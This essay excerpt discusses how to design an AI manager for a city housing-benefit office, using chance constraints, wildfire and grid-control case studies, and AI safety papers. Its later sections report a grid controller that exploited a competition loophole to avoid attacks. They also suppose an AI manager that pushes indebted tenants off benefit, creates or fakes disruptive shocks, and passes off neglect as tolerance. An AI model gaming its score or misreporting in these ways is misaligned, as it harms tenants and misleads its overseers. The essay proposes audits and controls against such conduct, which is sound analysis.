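| Raise payments at once | £2.88 million | Nothing |
| Raise them after a two-month wait | £2.40 million | £480,000 |
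| Raise them in twelve monthly steps | £1.56 million | £1.32 million |

The last policy gives the council the smoothest spending but is the worst for tenants, costing each of them £330. So the objection that officials impose disturbances on other people is a good one, but it doesn't support making stability the objective. The council can usually borrow or draw on reserves, while a tenant with £300 in savings can't do much of either.

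A city that took the objection seriously would absorb the disturbance in its own finances first. To raise payments at once, it would need an unbudgeted £2.88 million, and it would have to stop marking its manager down for spending that money.

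## Designing an AI manager that allows disturbance within limits

If the city stops penalising its AI manager for unbudgeted spending, it needs another way to keep the office from failing. It could limit the risk of collapse directly, and let spending and complaints vary freely while that risk stays low. Engineers, foresters and bank supervisors have methods for working within such a limit, though each method has failed at least once. The limit's reliability depends on how well the city knows where collapse begins.

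### A limit on risk instead of a penalty on variance

Engineers call a limit of this kind a chance constraint. Let $C_t$ be the cost in year $t$, $x_t$ a slow variable and $b$ its threshold. Over $T$ years, the manager has to

$$\text{minimise } E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(x_t > b \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \varepsilon$$

In the benefit office, let $x_t$ be the extra rent, in weeks, that the average tenant owes in the worst month of year $t$. Landlords pull out above 10 weeks, and the city accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of that in ten years. If the years are independent, the chance in any one year can be no more than about 0.1 per cent. If $x_t$ follows a bell curve with average $\bar x$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this means

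$$\bar x + 3.09\,\sigma \le 10$$

| | Calm office | Lively office |
|---|---|---|
| Average arrears in the worst month | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Standard deviation | 1 week | 2.5 weeks |
| Variance | 1 | 6.25 |
| Chance of crossing the threshold in ten years | 21% | 0.7% |

A penalty on variance favours the calm office, but the constraint rules that office out. The constraint does not penalise swings themselves. The manager can stay within the limit by damping swings or by clearing arrears, whichever takes fewer resources, so it can let a burst of reassessments through. But if average arrears reached 7 weeks, even small swings would be too risky, and the manager would have to suppress them.

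*Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal* summarises similar advice from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. He thinks that people's performance will always vary, and that an organisation should watch this variation and catch early any that could get out of control.

The constraint also has a weakness, because a manager that minimises cost will use up all the risk it is allowed. With a standard deviation of 1 week, arrears could average 6.9 weeks without breaking the limit. Jens Rasmussen, another safety researcher, pictured an organisation as a point moving inside boundaries, with pressure to save money and effort pushing it towards the unsafe edge. *Visualizing healthcare system variability and resilience* applies this model to a Swedish psychiatric clinic. To keep arrears from settling near the limit, the city should also count them as a cost well before they become dangerous.

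Power-grid research offers some evidence that rewarding survival works. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which began in 2019, software agents switch lines and connections in a simulated grid to prevent blackouts. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained a controller on a small grid with several rewards. When rewarded only for keeping the grid running, the controller did so for an average of 98 per cent of a four-week period, compared with 93 per cent under the method's original reward and about 56 per cent under a reward that combined several goals. It acted only when a line was close to its limit and ignored smaller changes.

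But the controller could find the limit by repeatedly blacking out a simulated grid, and a city can't experiment on its tenants that way.

### Estimating the edge

Suppose the city thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that landlords will leave at 5 weeks of arrears instead of 10. The lively office's risk over ten years then rises from 0.7 per cent to about 8 per cent, far above the limit. Nearly all of that 8 per cent comes from the possibility that landlords leave at 5 weeks.

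The risk estimate also assumes a bell curve. If extreme years are more common but the variance is the same (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the lively office's yearly risk is about eight times as high, even if the threshold really is 10 weeks.

The city would need about 3,000 years without a collapse to show from experience, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly risk is below 0.1 per cent. A hundred similar cities could provide that much evidence in 30 years, but only if they did not share shocks. The threshold can also move in the meantime, for instance as landlords borrow against their steady rents.

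Uncertainty about the threshold can lead a constrained manager to suppress all disturbance. To keep the risk below 1 per cent with a threshold of 5 weeks, an office with average arrears of 2 weeks would need a standard deviation of less than 1 week. The lively office would have to cut its swings in arrears by more than half to guard against a threshold that probably isn't there. It would often be easier to find the threshold by asking landlords and reading their loan agreements.

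### Letting small events run

Progressive suppression, in which crews leave mild fires alone and concentrate on more intense ones, did well in simulation. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organisers' account of the 2020 competition, reports that the leading teams' grid controllers used similar rules, such as doing nothing while no line was near its limit. In the benefit office, the AI manager might leave a burst of 500 reassessments alone but bring in extra staff for 5,000.

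This method fails when a small event grows and nobody responds in time. On 4 July 2025, lightning started a fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon. Two days later, the park's superintendent chose to "confine and contain" it, according to the Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026). The fire eventually burned about 145,000 acres. *Federal review faults leadership failures in Grand Canyon fire that destroyed lodge* (Montoya Bryan, 2026) reports that it destroyed a historic lodge and dozens of other structures and cost more than $141 million to fight.

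The park service at first blamed a wind shift that far exceeded forecasts, but the review found that many of the problems were foreseeable and preventable. People in charge lacked the right expertise or authority and did not readily use the available predictive tools. The Interior Department's new fire service concluded that it needed a "unified and aggressive approach". The findings support a narrower lesson at least as well, that an agency should let a fire burn only if it can tell early when to stop it and has the crews to do so. An AI manager might be better than people at spotting a change in conditions, but it would still need staff and money in reserve.

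### Disturbance on purpose

Foresters light prescribed burns in mild weather to remove fuel. In 2024, Kimberley Davis and colleagues combined the results of many studies of western American conifer forests and found that burning, with or without thinning the trees first, reduced the severity of later wildfires by 62 to 72 per cent, though the benefit faded after about ten years.

The Forest Service estimates that 99.84 per cent of its prescribed burns go to plan. It conducts about 4,500 burns a year, so around seven escape. In April 2022 an escaped burn in New Mexico merged with another fire that had smouldered since a winter burn. The combined fire covered more than 340,000 acres and was the largest wildfire in the state's history.

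A bank stress test is much safer because it disturbs only a model of the bank. Supervisors specify a severe recession and work out whether each bank would have enough capital to survive it. In 2009 American supervisors tested the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Confidence returned soon afterwards, although the government had also promised to supply any capital that banks couldn't raise themselves. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed a European test. Three months later it needed a rescue because it was running out of short-term funding. The test missed this because it examined only capital.

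Software companies deliberately disturb their real systems. Around 2010 Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off its servers at random during working hours so that engineers have to build a service that can cope with losing them. This practice became known as chaos engineering. In September 2014 Amazon, which hosts Netflix, had to restart many of its machines at short notice. These included 218 of the more than 2,700 servers running one of Netflix's databases, and 22 of those failed to restart, but the service stayed up. Practice with single servers had not been enough on Christmas Eve 2012, when a mistake at Amazon disabled the system that distributes traffic between servers and many Netflix customers lost service for hours.

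Netflix can safely switch off a server because another one does the same job. A city's benefit office can test the loss of a computer in the same way, because it has spares. But tenants who are evicted don't have spare homes, so the city should rehearse a wave of evictions only in a simulation.

### Probes, varied controllers and barriers

In August 1996, a blackout cut off about 7.5 million customers in western North America after power swings across the grid grew out of control. When engineers replayed the event in their standard computer model, the swings died away. They have since checked their models against deliberate tests on the real grid. In one gentle test, operators connect a giant electrical brake in Washington State for half a second and measure how quickly the grid settles, which the old model got wrong.

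Probing people is harder. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the emotional tone of the posts that 689,003 users saw, to learn whether moods spread. The effect was tiny, but the results caused an outcry when they were published in 2014, because Facebook had not asked the users for consent. A benefit office can avoid much of this objection by testing only increases, such as giving some tenants a slightly larger grant than the rules require.

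The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby gave a general reason for using several controllers. *Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that a controller needs at least as much variety as the system it controls. For example, a robot that handles seven types of box needs to tell all seven apart. Animals get some of this variety from overlapping controls. A benefit office could get it from a second model with different data, or from caseworkers who can overrule the first model.

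In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, each written separately to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. An identical backup can also fail to help. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996 after its guidance unit and the backup, running the same software, failed in the same way within a tenth of a second of each other.

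When the controllers fail, barriers limit how far the failure spreads. The benefit office could run each district's payments on a separate system, so that a fault in one would not reach the others. But a barrier rarely works without people to tend it. Alexandra Syphard and colleagues found in 2011 that strips of cleared land in southern California's national forests helped to stop large fires mainly where they gave firefighters access.

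A visible barrier can also start the rush it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed the markets on its first day and again on its fourth, when trading lasted less than half an hour, probably in part because investors hurried to sell before trading was halted. Regulators dropped the rule that night. If the city announced that it would freeze all payments once arrears reached 8 weeks, landlords might start leaving at 7 weeks.

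### Handing control back to people

Regular practice should keep staff able to take over from the AI. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots in a simulator and found that those with more recent practice flew more precisely by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann did not assign the pilots different amounts of practice, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of the result, but it fits the common experience that skills fade without practice.

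Handing control back to people for the first time in an emergency is dangerous. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had not trained for this at high altitude. They stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died.

Working manually on a quiet day would maintain the benefit office staff's basic skills, but it wouldn't prepare them for a surge. They would also need some drills in which invented claims arrive much faster than they can process them.

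### Training against an opponent

Designers can also expose the AI itself to disturbance before putting it in charge. Grid operators try to follow the "N-1" rule, that the grid should keep working after the loss of any single line or power station. To teach agents this kind of robustness, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, added an opponent to the L2RPN simulation. Once a day, at a random time, the opponent cut one of ten lines for four hours, favoring lines that were carrying unusually heavy loads.

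The table shows how several controllers scored with and without the opponent. Doing nothing scores 0, and completing every scenario scores about 80.

| Controller | Trained with the opponent? | Score without the opponent | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Yes | 71 | 61 |
| Huawei | Yes | 64 | 52 |
| Third-placed team | Yes | 74 | 45 |
| Strong entry from an earlier contest | No | 58 | 19 |
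| Simple rule that reconnects lines | No training | 26 | 11 |

The agents trained with the opponent did better even when nobody attacked. But different teams built the agents, and as Omnes and colleagues point out, the comparison includes only one strong agent trained without an opponent. A separate test measured how often the grid could have survived the loss of a line before the agent could react. Only Baidu's agent was clearly better prepared than the simple rule. The others probably relied on repairing damage quickly.

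Anguiano Batanero, Fernández Pascual and Barbero Jiménez (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, made a fairer comparison by training the same agents with and without an opponent that attacked the grid, which had five substations. They counted the training steps an agent needed before it could reliably run the grid for a week without attacks. On two weeks of data that the agents had never seen, their best design needed about 1.5 million steps on average when trained without an opponent and 0.11 million when trained with one.

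The average exaggerates the usual difference. The figures are consistent with one of the five runs without an opponent never succeeding and the other four taking about half a million steps each. In that case, training with an opponent would still have been four or five times faster, and more reliable.

Agents trained this way do worse under harder conditions. In their survey of the field, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) report that agents still struggle against the competition's opponent. Agents have even more trouble with an attacker that learns. *ROAM* (2026) trained agents to protect a grid by changing its settings so that an attacker's information goes out of date. Against an attacker trained to beat them, one of the main measures of their performance was 1.9 to 2.6 times worse in the most vulnerable cases.

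Training may not be necessary. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with no learned rule for choosing actions. It simulates the next ten minutes for each promising action and picks the best. On a grid with 118 connection points, it completed 189 of the 208 week-long scenarios in the 2026 competition's final test. The team had tried adding learned components but detected no benefit.

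This shows that exposure to line failures can make a controller better at handling them. This exposure works well partly because engineers know the physics of the grid and can simulate a lost line accurately, whereas nobody can simulate a panic among landlords nearly as well.

### A robust AI in a brittle society

An AI manager could become very good at surviving shocks while the institution around it became more fragile. Suppose the benefit office's AI can keep paying tenants during any network failure shorter than a week. Landlords notice, borrow more and keep less cash. An eight-day failure then does more damage than it would have before. Conversely, if landlords have savings and staff can make payments by hand, the city can cope with an AI that breaks down every month.

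Großmann (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Even if every AI system does what its users intend, harm can emerge from the way the systems interact with people, institutions and each other. It is therefore worth asking whether each proposal below would make the AI robust or make the society robust.

In *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, Jin and Lee (2025) use Nassim Taleb's term "antifragile" for AI that improves under stress. A robust AI withstands shocks and a resilient one recovers from them, but an antifragile one handles the next shock better because of the last. They recommend continuous monitoring and controlled exposure to rare events, mostly in simulations or small trials where failures are recoverable.

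Their mathematical argument compares the best policy, $\pi^*$, with the policy that looks best in the AI's flawed model of the world, $\pi^\dagger$. The gap is

$$\Delta = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi^\dagger)$$

where $V$ is a policy's real value. Suppose the policy that looks best appears to be worth 100 but is really worth 60, while the best policy appears to be worth 95 and is really worth 93. The gap is 33, and more training inside the flawed model won't close it.

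Jin and Lee conclude that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex settings, but their theorem proves only that someone could construct a flawed model that leads to disaster in any setting with at least three states and two steps. Real models might or might not be flawed in that way. Their practical advice still holds, because a model that has never encountered a rare event is quite likely to misjudge it. But the advice concerns the AI, and if an AI housing manager learned from real crises, its tenants would suffer while it improved.

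*Position: Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*, a paper by Sun, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the immune system as a model for an AI that resists known threats and recovers from unforeseen ones. The AI would combine fast and slow safety models with a "safety wind tunnel" that continually tests the system with simulated attacks. Like a bank stress test, the wind tunnel disturbs no one. It also has the same weakness as the stress test that Dexia passed, because people can't design a test for a risk they haven't foreseen, though a simulated attacker that learns might find some of these risks by chance.

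The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas instead proposes giving AI systems several bounded goals, much as an animal needs enough food, water and warmth but not unlimited amounts of any. A simple version is

$$\text{score} = -\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_i^*)^2$$

where each $x_i$ has its own target $x_i^*$ and weight $w_i$. Squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones. If the weights are equal, missing one target by 4 units costs 16, while missing four targets by 1 unit each costs 4. A manager with targets for arrears as well as spending could not easily buy flat spending with huge arrears, so this would be a real improvement on the city's score.

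Each term is still a stability objective, however, so the manager would have a reason to smooth everything on the list. Fixed targets also imitate biology poorly. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction*, a paper on teaching physiology, stresses that the body changes its own targets, as when it raises its temperature in a fever. Ranges would work better, with no penalty while arrears stay between, say, 0 and 3 weeks. But current AI systems might not respect such bounds. When Pihlakas and colleagues tested language models on bounded goals, the models often began maximising the quantities without limit. Critics also worry that a system with modest goals might build a second system without such goals if doing so were convenient.

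*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that regulators should treat each rule as an intervention to simulate, test and revise, because companies and users adapt to it, and compliance can increase while the harm moves elsewhere. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that slow institutions have long given societies a margin for error, and that advanced AI removes it by speeding everything up.

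Both diagnoses make sense, but neither gives a city much guidance on what to measure or when to intervene. Tenants also can't plan around rules that keep changing. The benefit office could keep revising its rules and still let tenants plan by making changes once a year and publishing them in advance.

### The benefit office's objective, line by line

A better version of the city's score might look like this.

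| Original | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance of spending from budget | No penalty, but a limit on the risk that reserves run out | Spending can rise when rents do |
| Number of complaints | Money owed to tenants but not yet paid, with each £1 counted as £3 | Silencing tenants no longer helps |
| Nothing about arrears | A limit on the risk that landlords leave, plus the cost of unpaid benefit | The slow variable now counts |
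| Monthly review | Yearly review by an outside auditor, looking ten years ahead | One calm month proves little |
| No restrictions on method | No fraud checks prompted by complaints, and no disturbance without the council's approval | Some ways of meeting a target are unacceptable |
| No role for staff | One day of manual work and one surge drill each quarter | Staff can take over |

Written as a formula, the manager has to

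$$\text{minimise } E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{120} (\text{running costs}_t + \text{overpayments}_t + 3 \times \text{shortfall}_t)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad P(\text{arrears} > b \text{ or reserves} < 0 \text{ in any of 120 months}) \le 0.01$$

Benefit that the office correctly pays does not count as a cost. If it did, the manager would gain by underpaying.

After the £60 rent rise, raising payments in twelve monthly steps left tenants £1.32 million short, which carries a penalty of £3.96 million under the new objective. The penalty is £1.44 million for a two-month wait and zero for raising payments at once. The manager therefore raises payments at once if the reserves can safely cover the £2.88 million. If they can't, it has to tell the council, which must then find more money or openly decide that tenants will wait.

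The factor of three and the 1 per cent are political choices. The threshold $b$ is a guess, so the city should run the calculation with several values of $b$ and be suspicious of any policy that is safe only at the highest.

### Gaming, consent and the licence to disrupt

A manager can game a resilience score as easily as a stability score. Krame Kadurha and colleagues report that their grid controller did so. Under the competition's rules, the opponent gave up its attack on a region if any line it could target there was already disconnected, so the controller kept one such line switched off in each region. In 764 simulated weeks it was attacked 62 times, compared with 2,378 when the team disabled this trick. A real attacker would have cut another line, and the grid would have had one fewer spare line.

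The controller still did well without the trick, completing 679 of those weeks instead of 706. But someone who looked only at the number of attacks would have greatly overestimated how much safer the grid had become. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes how the organisers tried to prevent something like this. They randomised the timing of attacks so that agents could not adapt to one particular opponent, but the loophole was in a different rule.

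An AI that manages benefits could lower average arrears by making it harder for the most indebted tenants to stay on benefit. An auditor would have to track the people who leave the benefit, choose the shocks in each stress test, and keep the details of the tests from the AI.

Consent is a harder problem. A forester who lights a prescribed burn risks other people's houses, and compensation after a failure can be slow and expensive. Congress has set aside more than $5 billion for victims of the 2022 fires in New Mexico. Small disturbances are easier to pay for. If a manual day delayed payments to 2,000 tenants by a day, giving each £10 would cost £20,000. But compensation is not a substitute for consent, and a vote among all tenants could still put the risk on a few of them. The city should give tenants a say in the programme and exempt anyone close to eviction.

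The most serious objection is that an AI allowed to cause disruption is dangerous. Rewarding it for recovering well from shocks gives it a reason to create shocks it can handle. A faulty or hijacked manager could pass off real damage as a test, and staff used to drills might wait too long to intervene.

Most of the benefit is available if the AI manager can leave disturbances alone but can't start them. People can schedule the drills, run them on a separate system and keep a way to stop them that the manager can't control. Even then, the manager could neglect a dangerous problem and describe its inaction as tolerance. So each time it decides to let an event run, it should record in advance the level at which it will intervene, and someone else should check that it intervenes at that level.
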